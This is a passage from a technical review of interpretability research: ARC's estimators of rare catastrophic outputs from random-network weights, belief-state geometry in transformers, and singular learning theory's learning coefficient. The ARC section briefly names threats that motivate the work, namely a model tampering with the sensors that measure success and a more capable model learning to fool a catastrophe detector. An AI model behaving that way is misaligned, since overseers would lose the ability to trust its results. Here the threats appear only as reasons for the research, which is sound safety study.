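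ARC argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap that about 10,000 samples can reveal. Different gates might share inputs in a way that lowers the average, and the explanation can include this. Or it might be that only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 patterns. The explanation can then name the ten bits, and the estimator can check every pattern. If there is only time to check half of them, it can assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, which is still slightly better than sampling. The argument is persuasive for these two kinds of circuit, but it doesn't show that every gap has one of these causes or a mixture of them.

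ARC hopes to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while sampling until the catastrophe occurs takes about 10¹⁸.

The principle's weak point is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe an attempt to replace the word with a formal condition. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so the sum of the errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always makes the corresponding sum finite, which requires only a slight improvement on sampling. Researchers or AI systems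 could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum and hoped that they turned out to be mechanistic.

They found such estimators for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and they verified it in Lean, so the original conjecture is very likely false. Hilton and colleagues say this only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to match sampling, not beat it. That seems right, but it leaves ARC without a formal test of whether an estimator counts as a success. Hilton and colleagues also regret spending about a person-year on a problem that AI systems predictably had a good chance of solving soon.

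### Cumulant propagation

The best support for the principle comes from MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output when its inputs are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers. Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the whole distribution through the network one layer at a time, without ever running the network on an input.

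The first step is to find the average of a single ReLU. If its input Z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

average of ReLU(Z) = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the average is 0.399. A similar formula gives the variance, which is 0.341.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, that computes

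ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y))

| Quantity | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) | 0 | 0.682 |
| Output, if the difference were Gaussian | 0.329 | |

The true average output is 0.282, so the estimate is 17 per cent too high. Everything up to the third row is exact. The error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, although it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when x and y are both negative. Sums of many independent terms are close to Gaussian, so with 256 ReLUs instead of two, half added and half subtracted, the error falls to about 0.04 per cent.

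In a larger network, units in the same layer share inputs, so the method also has to track how they vary together. The version called covariance propagation works as follows.

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and a covariance of 0 for every pair.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the table of covariances Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
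3. At each ReLU layer, treat the units as jointly Gaussian. Calculate each unit's new mean and variance from the formulas, and multiply the covariance of each pair by the probability that the first unit is positive and by the probability that the second is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and report its mean.

Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants of a distribution. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided it is, and fourth-order ones are related to how heavy its tails are. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones describe how far the activations are from Gaussian. The full method tracks cumulants up to order K. At a fixed depth, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

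ARC published the general idea in 2022, but a straightforward version is not accurate enough. The approximation for pairs of units works because two different units usually have a covariance of only about 1/√n, so ignoring its higher powers adds little error. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which isn't small, so the method has to calculate it separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate calculation and one other adjustment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

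### The speedup and its conditions

Running an MLP once takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling to a squared error of ε² takes about n²/ε² operations at a fixed depth. Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version of their method needs about n/ε², which is n times fewer. Much of this reduction comes from storing the large tables of higher cumulants in factored form.

The theorem applies only when the weights are independent Gaussians, the depth stays fixed as the width n grows, and ε² is at most about 1/n². At width 256, that is the accuracy of roughly 65,000 samples. The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, the activation used in the experiments. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, so it doesn't give the saving for any particular network.

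The experiments address this gap for networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four, they usually did 10 to 100 times better, and in some cases the method matched sampling with over 100 times fewer operations. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Its error seems to grow roughly as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth.

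These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the method often did worse than sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to unoptimised code. They expect better code to fix this, which is plausible for matrix operations, but they have not shown it.

### Rare events

To test low probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input is above 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

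An event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 5,695 samples, and if it does appear, the estimate will be 100 times too high. Guessing zero is better on average. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 per cent at this probability. It was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of around 1 in 50 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

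One alternative used samples to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the threshold, then applied the same formulas as cumulant propagation. It did worse, so cumulant propagation benefits from deriving these quantities from the weights as well as from its good formula for the tail.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on the estimated error instead of the error on samples. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The estimates may become unreliable once the weights are no longer random. They can also be wrong in the same direction at every step, while random sampling errors tend to cancel out.

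### Trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so ARC wants to begin with a good estimate and update it after each training step. ARC has not yet found a general way to update the estimate.

Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops everything above order K will miss them. ARC's first serious attempt at this problem studied networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights trained. The method approximates the network by a polynomial and stores the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. In principle, an algorithm can learn these coefficients as the network trains. Computing the average output from them requires summing an infinite series, and in 2025 ARC could do this by brute force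 only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It had made partial progress on more ordinary sizes. Even a complete solution would not cover networks with several trained layers.

An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), compared two kinds of method for estimating how often small trained language models produce some unlikely token. One fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into the tail. The other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token likely, runs the model on them and corrects for having oversampled them. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, and it needs no account of how the model works. This isn't strong evidence against ARC's approach, because the extrapolation methods were much cruder than cumulant propagation, but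 it is the only one of these comparisons that used language models.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms in a contest held with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive the weights of random MLPs and a fixed budget of operations, and have to predict the average activation of every unit in the last layer. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a set minimum share if the entry used less. Lower scores are better. The rules allow any method, including sampling.

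The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 hidden layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so if the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, the error of third-order propagation should fall by a factor of about 500. Success in the second phase would therefore show that such methods work in favourable conditions, which the first phase suggests are narrow.

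The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. One participant expected an announcement on 15 November, but the organisers had apparently not published the results by early December, so it is not yet clear whether the winners relied on sampling.

Reports from participants suggest that cumulant methods did well. 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, from September, describes a one-person team's cumulant-propagation program, which ranked about tenth, and puts its score at about 200 times better than pure sampling. The standard third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into compressing it. Another entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined three parts covariance propagation with one part sampling. It beat the organisers' baseline by 25 per cent, but an earlier version of 504aldo's program had scored nearly 40 times better on the same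 100 networks. 504aldo did not know how the leaders had outperformed both entries.

One of 504aldo's improvements saves computation by assuming that part of the fourth cumulant is a multiple of the covariance, with one multiplier per layer fitted to eight public networks. This halved the score, and nobody has explained why it works. The improvement is hard to classify because the program never samples an input, but applying a pattern from eight networks to all the others looks very much like the extrapolation that ARC's informal rule forbids.

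### The dispute over ARC's agenda

Random MLPs are a long way from ARC's goal. Its full plan is to watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it appears, give this record to an estimator as an explanation of the model, and train the model until the estimated probability of a catastrophe is acceptably low. ARC wants to follow training from the start because the finished weights alone might not reveal what the network does.

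In 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. There is still a case for the work, because ordinary training can correct only the failures that occur during training. A model that behaves well on every training input might still be dangerous in a situation that nobody has tried, and a good estimate from the weights could reveal this danger in advance. The agenda also breaks down into well-defined mathematical problems, and AI systems are now solving such problems quickly. Hilton and colleagues say that ARC has shifted effort towards conceptual work and infrastructure to make use of these systems.

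David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in a 2025 series of posts that the agenda was unlikely to work out as planned. The posts cover finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. ARC has since published the matching sampling principle and its results on random networks, so the situation has changed somewhat.

It has not changed much on finding explanations. ARC's June 2026 post, written in a personal capacity, admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". The post's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression of the weights, but it offers no general way to find one.

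Anomaly detection is less developed. It aims to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, for instance by tampering with the sensors that measure success instead of doing the task. The post says that probably no one at ARC can explain how it would work, and that it is mostly on hold.

Low probability estimation has made progress on random networks, but two difficulties remain even if the estimator works. First, it needs a description of the inputs. Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC would learn the input distribution from examples and use mechanistic reasoning only for the model. It justifies this on the grounds that training has optimised the model, possibly in ways that fool its developers, whereas nobody has optimised the world in this way. This argument is reasonable for homework questions but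 much less so for prompts that attackers write. Second, a model more capable than the catastrophe detector could learn to fool it, and then even an accurate estimate of how often the detector outputs 1 would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

Christiano's estimate of 10 per cent and Matolcsi's "unlikely" are similar forecasts. They disagree more about whether such odds justify the effort. The evidence so far can't settle that, because ARC's clear successes all involve random structures, while the obstacles concern trained models. An estimator that matched sampling on even a small network with every layer trained would be much stronger evidence than further speedups on random networks.

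## Predicting a transformer's internal geometry from its training data

ARC's estimators start from a network's weights, while another kind of theory starts from the training data and works out what a network has to represent to predict that data well. This theory comes from computational mechanics, which Filan (2024), in the AXRP episode *36*, describes as a subfield of physics that studies how to predict random processes. Simplex, a research organisation founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, applies computational mechanics to neural networks. Simplex has a grant from the Astera Institute, according to Mahalingam (2025) in *Understanding intelligence*.

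### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves randomly among a set of states and emits a token at each step. The current state alone determines the probability of each token and each next state. An observer sees only the tokens.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. State S₀ emits 0 and moves to S₁, which emits 1 and moves to S_R. S_R emits either bit with equal probability and returns to S₀.

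Even an observer who knows these rules has to work out which state the process is in. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it after every token:

new probability of state j = [sum over states i of (old probability of i) × (chance that i emits the token and moves to j)] / (total probability of the token)

Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees a 0. The process may have been in S₀ (probability 1/3), in which case it is now in S₁. Or it may have been in S_R and emitted a 0 by chance (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6), in which case it is now in S₀. It can't have been in S₁, which emits only 1s. The total probability of seeing a 0 is therefore 1/2, and dividing by it gives 1/3 for S₀, 2/3 for S₁ and 0 for S_R.

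| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. After the history 0, 1, the token after next must be a 0, while after 1, 0 it is a 1 with probability 3/4. A network that treated the two histories alike would therefore make worse predictions one step later, so training on the next token alone favors keeping track of the whole belief.

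Each belief is also a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The theory predicts that a trained network's activations will contain this arrangement of points. Simplex (2025) stresses that the arrangement comes from updating beliefs, so it is not visible in the tokens or in the process that generates them.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues used the Mess3 process for their main test. It has three states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its current state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

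Here the observer never becomes certain. If the observer starts from equal odds, seeing an A changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and then seeing a B changes them to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Each token maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. One token gives three triangles, two tokens give nine smaller ones, and so on. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

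Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences. For every possible input, they calculated the ideal belief and recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that best approximated the belief. When plotted, these sums formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables might find a pattern by chance, so they ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the network's inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20 per cent of the network's inputs, it still worked on the other 80 per cent. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

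This last control matters because results on other processes have been less favourable. X also read beliefs from transformers trained on four-state processes, with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but the readout was about as accurate for untrained transformers. A record of the last four tokens predicted the beliefs as well or better. The ideal belief in these processes depends mostly on recent tokens, which a transformer passes along even with random weights.

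The theory specifies which histories a network must distinguish but not where in the network this happens. Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on each layer alone but worked on the joined activations of all layers. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer only has to predict the next token, so the network can drop other distinctions before then. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. Still, the distances between points matched the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

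The theory also does not require that a simple weighted sum can recover the beliefs. Another researcher hand-built a transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form that such a sum can recover.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule handles one token at a time, and each update depends on the previous one. An attention layer gathers information from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer can compute instead, which is a sum with a separate correction for each token:

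approximate belief = starting belief + sum over tokens seen of (belief about the current state given only that token − starting belief)

In Mess3, if x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the correction for a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. At x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55 one place back, 0.30 two back and 0.17 three back. If each state emits its own token with probability 0.6 and the observer sees A and then B, adding the corrections to a uniform prior gives the A, B and C states probabilities of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13. The exact probabilities are 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

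Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in one-layer transformers. Attention decreased with distance at about the predicted rate, almost regardless of the tokens involved. The activations just after attention formed the fractal of the approximate beliefs, which the MLP then transformed into the fractal of the exact beliefs.

The theory also predicts when one attention head will not be enough. If x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation. Transformers with one head did predict such sequences worse, and those with two reached the predicted solution, in which one head supplies the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. This result is stronger than a good fit because it links a property of the data to a component the network needs. However, the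 formula fits less well when each token reveals a lot about the state, and the theory doesn't explain how the MLP makes its correction.

### Several hidden processes at once

Text presumably depends on many hidden variables, and a belief about all their combinations would take far too many numbers to represent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks track such variables separately. They ran five independent processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in a token reveals that it has five parts. The belief about each process has three components that add up to 1, so two numbers describe it. Five separate beliefs therefore need 10 numbers, while a joint belief over all 3⁵ = 243 combinations needs 242.

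At the start of training, about 100 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. By the end, 11 were enough. Separate beliefs would need 10 directions by this measure, and a joint belief would need 135. A model with four times as many numbers per position gave similar results, so limited space in the activations does not explain the small number of directions.

They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes it inaccurate to keep a separate belief about each process. If a token implies something implausible about one process, it was probably noise, so an ideal observer also discounts what it implies about the other four. The transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 directions within a few hundred training steps. The activations expanded into more directions later, but only when there was a lot of noise.

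Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate parts, and suggest that large language models face an even stronger constraint to use few directions. But in the noise-free run, the activations at first shrank to fewer directions than separate beliefs need. Part of the effect may therefore come from a more general tendency to learn simple structure first.

### Whether the network uses the beliefs

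As with other probes, a successful readout shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether the network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. When they shifted the activations along the directions found by ordinary regression, as if to change the network's belief, its next-token probabilities barely changed.

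The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + penalty)

Ordinary regression has no penalty, so it gives a weight of 100 to a direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00001, but only 0.2 to one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5. A penalty of 0.01 cuts the first weight to 0.1 and barely changes the second. In the Mess3 network, a single direction along which the activations hardly vary held 91.5 per cent of the squared weight.

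Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and kept the one that steered the network best. The readout's error rose about 40-fold and its fractal is visibly distorted, but the steering error fell by a factor of about 110, and the outputs mostly changed as the theory predicts. The network seems to use something close to the belief, but the near-perfect picture from ordinary regression seems to rely on directions that don't affect the output.

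This experiment still can't distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions. In Mess3, every belief corresponds to a different set of next-token probabilities, and Emneby and colleagues intervened at the final normalization, after which the network only produces its output. Any direction that controls the output at that point will also appear to control the belief. They did not try the XOR process, which would be a harder test because many of its beliefs share the same next-token probabilities.

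X's interventions have a similar limitation because they also came after the last layer. Replacing an activation with the average for a chosen hidden state brought the output closer to what that state would emit. In the easiest case, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When the tokens revealed little about the state, the choice of state made almost no difference.

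### Language models

Nobody knows the process that generates natural text, so nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs about it. A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could in principle generate any text, but this gives researchers no particular pattern to look for. The theory alone also does not predict how a network will generalize to sequences held out of its training data, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out.

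One way around the first problem is to put a known process in the prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models. They could read the ideal beliefs from Qwen3-1.7B's activations, and swapping in activations from another sequence changed the predictions as expected. For one type of process, the swap had no effect in the earliest layers, although the beliefs were already readable there. The beliefs were also readable in OLMo-2-1B, but even replacing all the activations at one position in a layer did not steer the model.

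Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate Bayesian updating from a limited window of recent tokens rather than carrying it out exactly. In Qwen, the internal values for such a window steered the model more reliably than those for two rival algorithms. Their conclusion partly agrees with the work of Piotrowski and colleagues, whose formula for attention is also a sum over past tokens that gives distant ones very little weight.

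The shape of the beliefs can also make steering difficult. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve and studied how its activations represent the curve's mean. For means from 300 to 700, the activations lie along a bent path. When they moved the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the model's predictions halfway were much too spread out. Moving the activations along the bent path instead largely avoided this problem.

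Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known process in ordinary-looking documents. While a language model wrote them, Jerpelea pushed the model's activations at each token along one of eight unrelated directions, which the process selected. The directions were ordered in a ring, and the process kept each one for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour. A new transformer with 110 million weights, trained only on these documents, tracked the ideal belief about the process's state with an R² of 0.49.

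Most of that score had little to do with the ring. A control model trained on text in which the process jumped to any of the other seven directions reached 0.41 on the same documents. The average activations for the eight states are better evidence. They fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, though the circle accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation between the averages.

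*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026, supported by Simplex) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief geometries that had not been planted there. The method groups related sparse-autoencoder features and fits a triangle, or a shape with more corners, to their combined activity. If the shape represents the model's probabilities over several possibilities, position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of examples, while none of three groups of randomly chosen features did. Three groups are too few for a strong comparison, because all three would fail 23 per cent of the time even if random groups also had a 5-in-13 chance of passing.

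One of the five groups seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Pushing the model towards a corner of the group's triangle produced matching text 42 per cent of the time, but the random groups scored up to 36 per cent. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

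## Tracking what a network learns through the shape of its loss

Predicting belief geometry requires knowing the process that generated the data, and nobody knows that process for ordinary text. Singular learning theory studies how a network's loss changes when its weights change slightly, which researchers can measure at any point in training without knowing how the data was generated. Like ARC, its supporters want to study networks as they learn, not only after training.

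Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same behaviour. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Classical statistics often assumes that each setting gives different behaviour.

### The volume of good weights

Take weights at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set. As ε shrinks towards zero,

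V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Apart from the logarithm, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the remaining error.

Suppose there are two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area π · ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² · b², they form a cross along the two axes. Its area is 4 · √ε · (1 + ½ · ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

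| Allowed error ε | Share of all settings, a² + b² | Share of all settings, a² · b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The loss a² · b² has a simpler solution than a² + b² because its weights need less precision. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, while a² + b² is zero only when both are. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this sense of simplicity to data compression by proving that the coefficient helps determine the length of a certain code.

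Redundancy can produce a loss like u² · v². *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs a + b − a·b, with both weights trained to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Someone who removed one weight at a time would conclude that neither matters. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u² · v², so the coefficient is 0 for each weight alone and 1/2 for the pair.

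Multiplying a term of the loss by a positive constant does not change the coefficient, so 100a² + b² also has λ = 1. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, each direction in which it rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, each direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing.

### Accuracy and complexity

Bayesian learning assigns probabilities to whole regions of weight settings and updates them as data arrive. A region's probability is higher when its free energy is lower. After n training examples, Watanabe's formula gives

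free energy ≈ n · loss + λ · log n

plus smaller terms. The first term measures accuracy and the second complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy counts for more as the data accumulate.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 697, so A is far more probable. After 100,000, they are about 50,115 and 49,345, so B is far more probable. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies are equal at about 19,800 examples, and another 1,000 examples make B about 8,000 times as probable as A. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from simple solutions to more accurate and more complex ones. It also predicts that, between solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable.

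### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large transformer. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes only the region around the trained weights. A program starts at those weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines the slope of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

nβ · (average loss over the steps − loss at the trained weights)

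where nβ sets how strongly the loss resists the noise. Without the pull, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) for each quadratic direction. Multiplying by nβ turns this into 1/2, as the definition requires.

The pull distorts the result. For a direction with curvature μ and a pull of strength γ, Ji and colleagues show that the contribution becomes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 1,000 contributes 0.498, but one with curvature 1 contributes only 0.08. The estimate therefore depends on the size of the curvature, which does not affect the true coefficient, and on settings the researcher chooses.

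One reply is to test samplers on networks where the correct answer is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) did this in *From Global to Local* with deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions and whose coefficients can be calculated exactly. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights, and the most faithful was one that adapts its step size to each weight. But they found no theorem guaranteeing that such samplers converge on losses like these, and transformers are not linear, so the accuracy of estimates for transformers is still uncertain.

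### Stages in two small transformers

Much of this work on neural networks comes from Timaeus, a research group launched in October 2023. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, but no MLPs. Estimating its coefficient took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

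| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common phrases and starts to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop, while the coefficient falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model predicts better from earlier text |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

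The other transformer had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. At first it predicted zero regardless of the examples, and then it learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of its normalization weights fell to zero in this period, and the coefficient dropped sharply.

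Training runs from other random starts had similar stages. The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes to match the stage boundaries and found none for the last stage of either model. The falls in the coefficient are also harder for the theory to explain, because its standard example, like the move from A to B, involves a rise. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

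A change in the coefficient also does not show what the network has learned. Barez and colleagues point out that an overall measure can change suddenly without a sudden change in any one component, and that knowing when the change happened does not identify the components responsible. Hoogland and colleagues agree that someone still has to interpret each change. But they claim that the coefficient can reveal a change before anyone knows what to look for, whereas a test for induction heads finds only induction heads.

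### Separating attention heads

Measuring parts of the network separately narrows the search. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured each of the 16 attention heads in the same 3-million-weight design by letting the sampler move only that head's weights while the rest stayed fixed.

The heads' curves started out alike and then diverged. When a standard clustering program grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, induction heads had low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences had high ones. This fits the idea that the coefficient measures complexity, since an induction head can be described by a short rule, while describing a memorising head takes a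 long list of sequences.

The coefficient can also be measured on different kinds of data. Two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head did more damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which suggests that it had partly specialised in code. The same approach revealed a previously unknown circuit that predicts common token sequences. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates but not the exact values.

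### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if some kind of data became slightly more common. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for instance, how a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. For a component C and a token in a given context,

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss when C varies, loss on this token − average loss)

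The covariance is computed over the weight settings that the sampler visits, so estimating it requires no retraining. Making a token more common makes settings that predict it badly less probable. If varying C does more damage in those settings, the expected damage falls and the susceptibility is negative.

Calculating this for every head and many tokens gives a table. *Structural Inference* (2025) used such a table to separate known groups of heads in a 3-million-weight transformer, and gave sampling quality as its main limitation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-weight Pythia model. Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that half of these groups match sparse-autoencoder features from a larger model. Random networks also yield features that are easy to describe, so the match would be more convincing alongside the same comparison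 for an untrained model.

### Steering training

The table can also be used in reverse, to find a change in the data that would produce a desired change in the network. If χ is the table and dμ is the desired change, the smallest suitable change in the data is approximately

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that is not square. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

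They first used it on the induction circuit of the 3-million-weight model. Using the table, they picked out tokens in repeated sequences and trained four models at each of four weightings of these tokens. Ignoring the tokens prevented induction heads almost entirely. Counting them two or four times made the heads form sooner, and models with the fourfold weighting often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The susceptibilities were useful here for identifying the relevant tokens, though it is unsurprising that a network needs repeated text to learn to continue repetitions.

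A second experiment is a better test because the effect was harder to guess. Transformers learned to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training data. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The training data contained no strings that would distinguish the rules, such as ")(", which has equal numbers but incorrect nesting. Wang and Murfet added strings on which both rules agreed, chosen to change the two coefficients by different amounts, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

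| Training data | Average accuracy on incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers |
|---|---|
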